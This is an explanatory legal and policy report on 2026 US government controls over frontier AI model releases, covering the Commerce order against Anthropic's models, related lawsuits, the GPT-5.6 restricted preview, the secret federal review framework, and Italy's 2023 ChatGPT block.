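Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, apply this history to AI. They expect courts to protect the algorithms behind a model but probably not its weights, which, like object code, people cannot read. They also expect courts to protect text a person produces with a model's help as that person's own speech. On this view, Fable 5's users had a stronger free-speech claim than its owner had in the weights, and the model itself had no rights.

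The government would reply that it restricted a function and had no interest in anyone's message. Officials feared that Fable 5 would help people break into computers, a harm that does not depend on persuading anyone. Courts also tend to defer to the executive on national security.

The outcome could depend on which test a court applied. Courts uphold a classic prior restraint, such as an order against publishing a particular article, only if publication threatens direct, immediate and irreparable harm. The public evidence about Amazon's bypass falls well short of showing such harm. Mark and Scher think courts would be more lenient towards a licensing system for AI models, including for online access, because such a system gives developers procedural protection. The June letter gave Anthropic little such protection, with no published standard to meet and no date for a decision. EFF accepts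 that real cybersecurity risks may justify limited rules, and much of its criticism concerns the lack of clear and fair standards.

Mark and Scher also see an obstacle unrelated to speech, the major questions doctrine. Courts applying it expect Congress to clearly authorise an agency's most consequential policies, so Mark and Scher believe a system for approving AI models would need new legislation. Commerce could argue that one letter to one company is not such a system, but that argument would be weaker if the department used similar letters to control one release after another.

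### Legion's lawsuit

Anthropic did not sue over the June order, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose, California, company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, filed *Legion LegalTech v. United States* in federal court in Washington on June 23. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the company claimed that the order went beyond the export and sanctions statutes and violated the Administrative Procedure Act. It asked the court to set the order aside and planned to seek an injunction while the case was pending.

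A plaintiff in federal court needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a ruling could remedy. Anthropic plainly had standing because it received the letter. Legion's position was less direct. It claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and called the damage to its business "existential". The government could have argued that Anthropic chose to cut off American customers without being told to. But *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that some of Legion's developers were Canadians working from Canada. The letter's terms covered those developers, so Legion had a good argument that the order caused at least part of its loss.

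Commerce could also have invoked the export statute's exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act. But as Lawfare explained when discussing the Pentagon dispute, a bar on lawsuits over actions taken under a statute does not protect actions the statute never authorised. Legion's claim that Commerce had exceeded its powers might therefore have survived even if its procedural claim had failed.

Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion filed. Legion then dropped the suit, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from its law firm, Spencer Fane. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about "whether a federal agency can shut off commercial AI infrastructure without warning", a question the dismissal left open.

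### Why a short ban may escape review

Legion would probably have had trouble continuing its case. The Constitution limits federal courts to live disputes, and a case becomes moot when a ruling can no longer give the plaintiff anything. Judges must check for this even if neither side raises it, as the First Circuit's *Order dismissing appeal as moot* (2026) restated in June. In a brief in an unrelated case, the U.S. government (2026) cited a 2020 Supreme Court decision that found a case moot because the challengers had already received "the precise relief" they had requested. Commerce could have made the same argument against Legion once Fable 5 was back online.

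Mootness can even erase a judgment that a challenger has already won. The Defense Department lost a district court case over its policy on fast-track citizenship for foreigners in the armed forces, then rescinded the policy. The D.C. Circuit (2025), whose decisions bind the court where Legion sued, dismissed the case as moot. It also cancelled the judgment against the department because it saw no sign that officials had rescinded the policy to avoid review.

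There are two main exceptions. Under the first, voluntary cessation, a defendant who stops the disputed conduct must show that it cannot reasonably be expected to resume. The Supreme Court applied this strictly in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), where the government had taken a man off the No Fly List during his lawsuit and promised not to relist him based on the information it then had. The justices unanimously let the case continue because the promise did not rule out relisting him for the same sort of conduct.

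The second exception covers conduct that is "capable of repetition, yet evading review". The conduct must be too brief for a court to decide the case in time, and there must be a reasonable prospect that the same plaintiff will suffer it again. An 18-day ban easily meets the first condition. The second is harder to meet. When he partly restored Mythos 5, Lutnick had reserved the right to change the licence terms, and an official had said that any model at that level would have to go through the administration. But Commerce had never issued such an order before, and Anthropic had promised to give officials early access to future models, which made another surprise less likely. Legion would have had to show that it, and not just some other company, was likely to lose a model again.

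A court could reasonably have ruled either way, and Legion had a fair argument under *Fikre*. But Legion already had its product back and would have been paying lawyers mainly to settle a principle.

### The Pentagon order that Anthropic did fight

Anthropic had shown three months earlier that it was willing to sue the government. Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, wanted AI contracts to allow any lawful use. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its limits on military use but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave the company three days to accept, and it publicly refused. President Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company.

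The government then formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic learned of Hegseth's determination by email on March 4, and that two days later the Pentagon ordered the removal of its products within 180 days. Anthropic had to sue in two courts because one of the laws requires challenges to be filed directly in the D.C. Circuit. It won a preliminary injunction in California on March 26. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

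The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled almost entirely for Anthropic on August 27 in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). But on September 25 the D.C. Circuit rejected the company's other challenge by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| Question | District court in California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
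| Which law? | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Was there evidence of a risk? | Very little, and the government had abandoned its main argument | Yes, because built-in limits had stopped Claude from doing some government tasks |
| Was the notice adequate? | No, Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first | Yes, prompt notice and a chance to respond afterwards were enough |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
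| Result | Designation and wider bans unlawful | Exclusion from Pentagon systems stands |

The difference over notice comes partly from the statutes. Section 4713 lets an agency act first and give notice later when there is an urgent national security need, but the California judge found that the government had shown no urgency.

The courts interpreted the government's motive differently from the same events. The California judge noted that Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance", and that the government had announced its measures the day after Dario Amodei's public refusal. The government had also threatened to compel Anthropic's services as essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with a fear that the company would sabotage them. The D.C. Circuit majority gave more weight to a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude in a military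 operation already under way. The dispute had left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform as needed.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when the legislative record showed that Congress had other threats in mind. The request was still pending on November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably rehear the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

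The September ruling would help Commerce in any future dispute over an order like June's, because the court accepted quick action on security grounds with the explanation to follow. But under section 4713, the head of the agency must first find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Nobody has shown that Commerce made such a finding before it took two models offline worldwide.

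### Why sue over one order and negotiate over the other

The most obvious difference is that Anthropic could end the June dispute by improving a filter, whereas it could satisfy the Pentagon only by dropping limits it considered essential to its founding purpose. The president had also announced that the government would never do business with Anthropic again. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of restrictions could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

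A lawsuit was also less promising in June than in the Pentagon case. Anthropic had waited 17 days for its injunction in that case, and 17 days into the June ban it had almost reached a settlement. In the Pentagon case it could also quote hostile public statements by the president and Hegseth as evidence of retaliation, but the June order was a short letter based on a legal theory that was at least plausible, and officials said they wanted the models back online.

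Anthropic's policy position may have mattered too. A few days before the letter arrived, Amodei had argued in an essay that the government should be able to block a frontier model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks. He also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, so the company could have challenged the procedure without contradicting the essay. But it would have been contesting a power that its chief executive had just recommended, and suing the department whose cooperation it needed for its next release.

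Anthropic made promises about future launches in its negotiations with Commerce, and Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* counts those promises among the conditions of Fable 5's return. A judge reviewing the order could have upheld it or set it aside, but could not have required such promises in exchange for lifting it. Customers like Legion are freer to sue because they need nothing from Commerce, but they no longer have a case once the developer and the department reach a deal.

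## GPT-5.6 and the federal review framework

Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI also held back a new model, at the administration's request rather than under an order. It offered GPT-5.6 to about 20 customers on June 26, 2026, and to the public on July 9. At the time of the request, the administration was still designing a voluntary review of frontier models under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump had signed on June 2.

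### The draft that failed in May

The White House had been planning some kind of review since the spring. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the White House had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on its first ideas by early May, and that some officials wanted the government to see new models before anyone else but not have the power to block them.

Trump was due to sign the order on May 21 in front of the leaders of five AI companies. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the executives were already in the air. David Sacks had telephoned the president that morning without telling other officials. He reportedly passed on an industry fear that voluntary review would become a licensing system, slow American developers and let China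 take the lead. Trump similarly told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of the country's lead.

The leaked draft provided for a 90-day review before a model's release. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, noted that developers had recently released six models in three months. At that pace, CAISI might have had several models under review at once.

Others in the president's coalition wanted the order or something stronger. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly led a White House group that took the risks seriously and wanted Trump to sign. A few days before the ceremony, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump allies had urged the president to make testing mandatory.

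Frazier and Rozenshtein thought Sacks's side had misjudged its own interests. The draft was already voluntary and contained a clause against licensing. Without it, they argued, officials would still seek access to new models, but privately and on terms that varied from case to case. They accepted that 90 days was a real drawback and that a voluntary programme can become a template for a mandatory one, but thought the security benefit outweighed both.

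The version Trump signed on June 2 cut the review from 90 days to 30 and kept the clause against licensing word for word. Sacks's side got a shorter review, but Frazier and Rozenshtein did not yet have the settled procedure they wanted, because agencies had another 60 days to write one. The Anthropic ban and the GPT-5.6 request both came during those 60 days.

### How a model becomes covered

The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, requires the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks, to develop classified tests of how well a model can attack computer systems. They must also set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides whether a particular model has reached that score, after consulting CISA and White House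 advisers.

The test concerns only cyber capabilities, so the order as worded would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon. The order does not name CAISI, the government's usual tester of AI models, and it gives CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, only a consulting role.

A developer that chooses to take part goes through three stages:

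1. It asks the government whether a model still under development is covered.
2. It gives officials access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the planned release to other "trusted partners".
3. It works with officials to select those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

The 30 days come before the partner stage, although press reports often describe them as a wait before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partner stage may last, so the delay before the general public gets a model can exceed 30 days, as the law firm Fenwick points out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*.

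Section 3(c) rules out reading the section as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This gives developers limited protection, because it takes away no power that an agency already has under another law, and section 5 expressly preserves such powers. Commerce could therefore send Anthropic an export-control letter ten days later without breaching the order's wording, even though the letter fitted badly with its spirit. Section 5 also prevents developers from suing to enforce any part of the order, including section 3(c).

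### Thirteen days of limited access

OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before the launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed it at the White House in early June. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked the company to limit the release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios knew of no earlier case in which the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

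On June 24 Altman also spoke with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. A source told Axios that officials had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, and that models this capable would now get the same treatment. In a memo the next day, obtained by The Information, Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". He hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later.

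OpenAI launched three versions on June 26: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. All three went only to the approved customers. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the release, but had not expected officials to approve each customer or to limit the launch to around 20. OpenAI's announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), used milder language than Altman's memo. It described partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean only that OpenAI sent officials a list.

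The published evidence partly supported the officials' concern about Sol. On ExploitBench, a test of the ability to turn software flaws into attacks, OpenAI found Sol competitive with Claude Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. But when OpenAI tested it on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the components of an attack but did not assemble a complete attack by itself. OpenAI therefore rated it below "Critical", the highest cyber risk level on its own scale.

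The reason for delaying Terra is less clear. OpenAI described its general performance as comparable to GPT-5.5's, and anyone could already use GPT-5.5. The best argument for delaying it is that all three versions improved considerably at cyberattack tasks when OpenAI let them reason for longer. A cheap model with enough computing time might therefore have come closer to Sol than its general scores suggested.

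OpenAI complied with the arrangement, calling it a short-term step towards wider availability, but said it should not become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer networks. Altman did not object to extensive safety testing, but wrote in an X post quoted by DW, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

CAISI's testing continued into July, with OpenAI's technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and the company announced that night that it would release all three versions on July 9. A White House official rejected the "green light" description in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026): "No such permission is required or granted."

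### Why a request was enough

OpenAI would have faced no legal penalty for ignoring the request and releasing GPT-5.6 to everyone. But it had just seen Commerce force a rival's two newest models offline in a day, and one of them, Fable 5, was still unavailable when the preview began. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the export controls worked as an implicit threat to every later frontier model.

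The company also had a lot to lose in a quarrel. The government is an important customer for the leading developers, and OpenAI was exploring a public share offering, as O'Brien (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. Investors would not have welcomed a dispute over whether it could sell its main product.

Fear may be only part of the explanation. OpenAI also said it phased the release for safety, because tests cannot capture every way people might combine a model with other tools. But Altman said the preview replaced "the open access launch we were planning on". If so, OpenAI would probably not have restricted the model this tightly on its own.

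A judge would have had little to examine, because a challenge under the Administrative Procedure Act normally needs a final agency action. The Supreme Court defined this in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) as a decision that completes an agency's deliberations and has legal consequences. A request that a company is free to refuse has no legal consequences, at least on paper. In court, the White House would first have cited its insistence that timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

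An older line of cases addresses informal government pressure. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that could not ban books but sent distributors notices about titles it found objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The Court considered the practical effect of the notices. OpenAI could have argued similarly, citing the Anthropic letter as evidence that the request carried a threat. It would have had to show that releasing a model counts as protected speech, which is unsettled, and that it had given in to pressure. Its own statement about a sensible short-term step would have undercut the second claim.

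Customers were in an even weaker position. When Legion LegalTech lost access to Fable 5, it could cite a government letter, but a business that wanted GPT-5.6 in June could cite only OpenAI's decision not to sell it yet. The delay also lasted less than two weeks.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that appointees were deciding "who's in and who's out" with no law or process. A formal order would have been easier for her to challenge, because Congress and the courts can demand the reasons for it.

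### Who picks the partners

Shortly after the limits on GPT-5.6 ended, reports appeared that officials wanted lasting control over early access. Until then, Anthropic had chosen the members of Project Glasswing, and OpenAI ran Daybreak, a similar programme for cyber-defenders. On July 17, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people who said the administration had begun to decide which companies could use the newest models. One of them expected that the government would have to explicitly approve each partner in such rollouts from then on.

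The reported mechanism was Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse the administration launched that week to find and repair software flaws with private companies. Trump's order provides for such a clearinghouse under the Treasury, but only to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of repairs. Under section 3, officials and the developer choose partners together in a voluntary process. If the White House alone approved customers through Gold Eagle, as CNBC's source described, it went beyond the order's text.

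The White House denied this too. An official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases and that companies take part in testing and meetings voluntarily. The denial covers the timing and scope of releases but does not fully address the report, which was about who gets access before a release. The anonymous sources were partly describing plans. Customer-by-customer approval had happened for GPT-5.6 and for the partial return of Mythos 5, but in July it was unclear whether it would become routine.

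Early access is valuable because a company left off the list has less time to repair its systems before attackers catch up, and a competitor may have the better tool. Frazier and Rozenshtein warned in May that helping to select partners would let officials pick winners and losers, especially if they relied on a classified test. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical administration that secretly gives one political party's national committee an early model before an election and refuses the other. Nobody has alleged that this has happened, but an unpublished list would make it hard to detect.

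### A finished framework that outsiders cannot read

The agencies had until August 1 to design the voluntary framework. On August 3 a White House official said they had met the deadline, but would not tell Axios what the document contained or when companies would start to use it (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The next day officials went through it with invited companies, including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and said they did not intend to publish it. Fortune (2026), citing Politico, reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already seen a draft in late July and submitted edits.

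Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended those briefings. By their account in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), a covered model is a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define either term. "National security risks" is also broader than the cyber test in Trump's order. During the 30 days, the framework would limit which employees can use the model and require secure storage and detailed access logs. Several offices would share the review. Officials encouraged companies to submit nearly finished models, which makes sense for testing safeguards but leaves developers little time to fix a serious problem before launch.

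The framework leaves out open-weight models and expressly does not restrict them after release. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, reported that officials told the companies they might change this. Nobody can recall published weights, so a check before release matters most for open models. The exemption is easier to defend on practical grounds than technical ones. Many of the best open models are Chinese, and a voluntary American review would not reach their developers. Reviewing only American open models would delay them while users downloaded Chinese ones. CNBC's July report coincided with the launch of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which had largely caught up with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

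Critics quickly called for the framework to be published. Chris McGuire, the former Biden official, called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Five Democratic senators, led by Kirsten Gillibrand, wrote to the administration about its "unpredictable approach", citing both the Anthropic letter and the GPT-5.6 request. By September, a coalition from left and right was asking for the text (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). The administration had still not released it by October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic matters that remained unclear, including which models the framework covers and who may read it.

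### What secrecy protects

The White House did not answer when Semafor asked why it was keeping the framework private. The best reason others have given is that developers who knew the exact test tasks could train a model to score just below the threshold without making it any less dangerous. Siméon Campos, the founder of an AI start-up, similarly said in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that laboratories might try to "game" benchmarks. A foreign intelligence service could also learn from the tasks which weaknesses and methods of attack the NSA considers important. Companies also have secrets to protect, since they hand over unreleased models, and the order promises them confidentiality.

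These are good reasons to classify the test questions and the results for a particular model. They do not apply to most of a framework, such as how a company applies, how long each stage lasts, who chooses the partners and how a company can object. The order requires the benchmarking to be classified but neither requires nor forbids publication of the framework, as Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) pointed out. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that favours stronger federal rules, complained in Fortune (2026) that a rulebook for protecting the public does not work if only the companies know what is in it.

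Critics also believe that secrecy favours the largest developers. These companies have read the rules and in some cases edited them, while open-source developers mostly missed even the preview, according to Stan. A newcomer that trains a strong closed model does not know when the government will regard the model as covered, so it cannot tell investors or customers when the model will go on sale. Semafor reported industry concern that companies that had not been briefed might decline to take part because they know too little about the process. That would harm security as well as competition, because officials would see fewer models.

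The advantage is limited because the largest developers currently face most of the delay. Companies with less advanced systems will probably fall outside the framework, and open models are exempt. The disadvantage mainly affects companies that are about to become one of the largest developers. Publishing the procedure would remove much of that disadvantage with little harm to the classified tests.

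### Models released since August

The developers' main releases went ahead in the autumn, but it is unclear what role the framework played. Google had already given the government early access to a specialised model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, in July. OpenAI began a phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra on September 3 (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach "Critical" for cyber risk on the company's scale, a level GPT-5.6 had not reached. According to ITmedia NEWS (2026), a Japanese technology outlet, OpenAI limited the released version to defensive uses to prevent misuse and opened the more advanced functions in stages through Daybreak.

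Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the company chose the stages of such a launch, the government asked for them, or the two agreed on them. One of Conner's questions was whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on launch day, partly answers it. The card includes evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute, so the framework did not stop at least one ally from testing the model.

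The same uncertainty applies to delays. In late September OpenAI pulled the release of GPT-6.1 amid security worries (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*). If the government published a review procedure, an outsider could at least ask whether the model had entered review and what stage it had reached.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9. As in June, only the Fable version is open to the public. Anthropic said in its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, that organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. The launch was uneventful, as one would expect whether the review worked well or made no difference.

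In early October the president gave charge of AI policy to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, naming him to co-lead a task force with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. Trump called it the "Super Intelligence Force", according to Ruberry (2026) in *Trump unveils AI task force*. The task force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the federal government's responsibility, according to the Wall Street Journal, as cited in Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026). In mid-October, Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that it had adopted its charter.

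The report is due in about February 2027 and could confirm the framework, replace it or recommend that Congress act. The midterm elections on November 3 had no direct effect on the system, because an executive order does not depend on Congress and the new members do not take their seats until January. The elections may matter later. The Center for American Progress had urged the next Congress to make hearings on the Anthropic and OpenAI cases a top priority if the outgoing Congress would not hold them.

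### Is it licensing?

Both the Center for American Progress, which wants more regulation of frontier AI, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who wants less, have called the result de facto licensing. Thierer told Semafor that the administration seemed likely to produce something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than its predecessor had. The Center argues that officials set the standard, choose who gets a model early and influence when the public gets it, and that these steps together amount to licensing even though no single one would.

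The White House has consistently answered that no company needs permission to release a model. It can cite section 3(c), the lack of any penalty for declining a review, and the exemption for open models. A company that declines a review can still sell its model, which would be unusual under a licensing system.

The White House describes the law, while its critics describe what a sensible company would do, so the two sides are partly talking about different things. The dispute could be settled if a developer refused a review of a covered model and released it anyway, but no such case is publicly known. For now, the best evidence is the GPT-5.6 episode. OpenAI preferred an open launch and had made its own safety assessment, but it still waited thirteen days for the government to finish testing. During that time it needed the government's consent in practice, whether or not the law required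 it.

This does not mean that every frontier release now needs government consent. The Center for American Progress treats the July "green light" as formalising government approval, but that phrase came from one unnamed source and the White House disputed it the same day. The request was also a stopgap, made after the order was issued but before its procedure existed. The autumn launches are equally consistent with a system that has settled into ordinary consultation and one in which developers have learned to get agreement before they announce anything.

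A formal licence would in some ways serve developers better, because licensing laws usually specify what an applicant must submit, how long the agency has to decide and where to appeal. OpenAI had none of these protections in June, though it faced many of the burdens of a licence. Sacks and his allies had opposed the May draft a few weeks earlier because they feared that a voluntary review would turn into licensing.

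### How the framework differs from the June letter

The framework comes earlier than the letter did and is much gentler. The comparison below relies on the text of the order and reports of the August briefings.

| | Letter to Anthropic | Framework |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Three days after public release | Before a model reaches its first trusted partners |
| Legal force | Licence requirement with criminal and civil penalties | None |
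| Models covered | Two named models | Closed models that the NSA director designates |
| Time limit | "Until further notice" | Up to 30 days of government access, then a partner stage of no fixed length |
| Who chooses early users | Commerce, once it began to restore access | Officials and the developer together |

Reviewing a model before release avoids the worst feature of the June ban, since no customer loses a product it already relies on. It also gives officials time to test a suspected weakness before deciding how seriously to take it.

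The framework makes the grounds for government action clearer to the companies inside it. They can ask early whether a model is covered, whereas Anthropic learned in a telephone call what the government would not tolerate. Companies outside the framework know that hacking ability matters, but not what level the government considers too high.

The GPT-5.6 request came closer to being proportionate to the evidence than the letter did. Officials asked for a limited preview of a model that rivalled Mythos Preview on one benchmark in its maker's own tests, and they ended the preview in under two weeks. But they published no results, so outsiders cannot check whether CAISI found anything that justified the wait, or whether a preview for more than 20 customers would have been just as safe.

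Equal treatment remains the hardest test to apply. OpenAI received a request and Anthropic an order, partly because Anthropic's model was already on sale and OpenAI's was not. The exemption for open models is a clearer inequality, because an open model avoids the review even if it has the same hacking ability as a covered one.

The 30-day limit is close to a stated exit condition, and Anthropic had nothing similar, but it ends only the government's period of access. The order does not specify what happens if officials object to what they find, or what result would allow a model to move from trusted partners to the public. For GPT-5.6, the condition was apparently that the relevant agencies had finished testing and were satisfied, which a developer cannot prepare for as it can for a published score.

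Independent review is the framework's weakest point. Several agencies take part, so one official is less likely to act alone than in June, but all of them answer to the president. The order gives developers no way to appeal the NSA director's decision and gives companies left off the list of partners no way to ask why.

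## Italy's month-long block on ChatGPT, 2023

Three years before the June ban, OpenAI closed ChatGPT to users in Italy after an order from the national data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante). The closure lasted from April 1 to April 28, 2023. The Garante published its conditions for ChatGPT's return during the block, which Commerce never did for Claude Fable 5.

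### An order from a regulator

The Garante's inquiry began with a software bug that showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations on March 20, 2023. OpenAI confirmed that users might also have seen subscribers' names, email addresses and the last four digits of their payment cards. On March 30, the Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, signed an urgent order without waiting for the other three board members. Such an order lapses unless the full board confirms it within a month (Il Foglio, 2023). The board confirmed this one on April 8.

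The Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that lets a national authority temporarily limit a company's use of personal data. It had no power to ban a chatbot as such, but ChatGPT cannot work without processing what its users type, so OpenAI blocked access from Italy. Because the order was based on location, OpenAI could keep serving everyone else. Anthropic could not do the same in 2026 because the order it received was based on nationality.

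The GDPR requires data protection authorities to be independent of government, so the Italian cabinet could neither impose the block nor lift it. The Garante could act only on breaches of privacy law, not on the trade or diplomatic concerns that a minister may weigh. Jeremy Bertomeu, an accounting professor at Washington University in St. Louis, sees this independence as a fault. He complains in Savat (2023), *A cautionary tale*, that the authority acted "without any consultation of affected parties or elected officials".

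### Four grounds and nine conditions

*The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) summarises the March order's four grounds and the GDPR articles behind them. OpenAI had 20 days to reply and faced a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, according to the press release reproduced in Otto Schmidt's *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA* (2023).

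On April 3 OpenAI asked for a meeting, and its top managers spoke to the Garante's board by video two days later. On April 11 the Garante issued a second order, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), with nine conditions. OpenAI had to meet the first seven by April 30, and the block would be suspended from the day it did. The other two required a publicity campaign about the use of personal data in training by May 15 and a plan for checking users' ages by May 31.

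The table sets the main conditions against what OpenAI reported on April 28, as Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) records it.

| Ground for the block | Condition for return | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|
| People did not know how OpenAI used their data | A clear notice for users and non-users, shown before registration | A privacy policy on training, with links on the home, log-in and registration pages |
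| No legal basis for collecting personal data to train the model | Stop relying on the user contract, choose consent or "legitimate interest", and let people object | Legitimate interest, with forms for objecting |
| ChatGPT gave false information about people | A tool for correcting it, or for erasing the data if correction was impossible | Research on correction still under way; requests accepted by email or form |
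| No age check, though the service was for people aged 13 and over | An age gate based on the user's stated age | New users enter a birth date; existing users confirm their age |

### Did the changes answer the grounds?

OpenAI told ANSA that it had "met or clarified" the issues (*ChatGPT available in Italy again*, 2023). This was fair, since it had met some and only clarified others.

OpenAI responded most fully to the complaint about the lack of information. Its response on the legal basis was weaker, partly because the Garante's condition for lifting the block was narrower than its complaint. The Garante had objected to the mass collection of personal data for training, much of which came from the open internet and concerned people who had never used ChatGPT. But it told OpenAI to change the legal basis only for users' data. Non-users got a right to object, which helps only those who suspect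 their data is in the training set.

The changes did little about false information. OpenAI could not yet make the model state a particular fact correctly, and the Garante had anticipated this by accepting erasure in place of correction. The age gate stopped only children who gave their true age. It also admitted 13- to 17-year-olds who said a parent had agreed, although the April order, read literally, called for a gate that kept out everyone under 18. None of the nine conditions concerned the security failure that had started the inquiry.

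The Garante nevertheless let the service return. It welcomed the progress and said its investigation would continue, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy, but OpenAI still under review* (2023). This was reasonable if the aim was to end the most obvious breaches quickly and leave the harder questions to a full inquiry.

OpenAI was less accommodating once ChatGPT was back online. For the publicity campaign, it offered advertisements in two newspapers, a web page, a planned video and a newspaper interview with its chief technology officer, Mira Murati. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not agreed the content with it beforehand, and in June it judged that a revised plan with radio and television messages was below expectations. The Garante had reserved the right to take urgent action again but did not reimpose the block. In September, OpenAI announced that it would check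 ages through an outside company, Yoti, which can examine identity documents or estimate a person's age from a selfie.

### What programmers did without ChatGPT

The block gave economists a natural experiment because it came without warning and affected only one country. Using a method called difference-in-differences, they could compare Italians with similar people elsewhere, before and after April 1, and attribute any change unique to Italy to the block.

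Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) published the first results, in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, while ChatGPT was still offline. They followed about 8,200 people in Italy, Austria and France who used GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Among Italian users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing a finished piece of software on a given day fell by about half in the first two working days of the block, a drop of 1.2 percentage points from an average of 2.4%. The effect had disappeared by the third day, and programmers who listed no organisation showed no effect.

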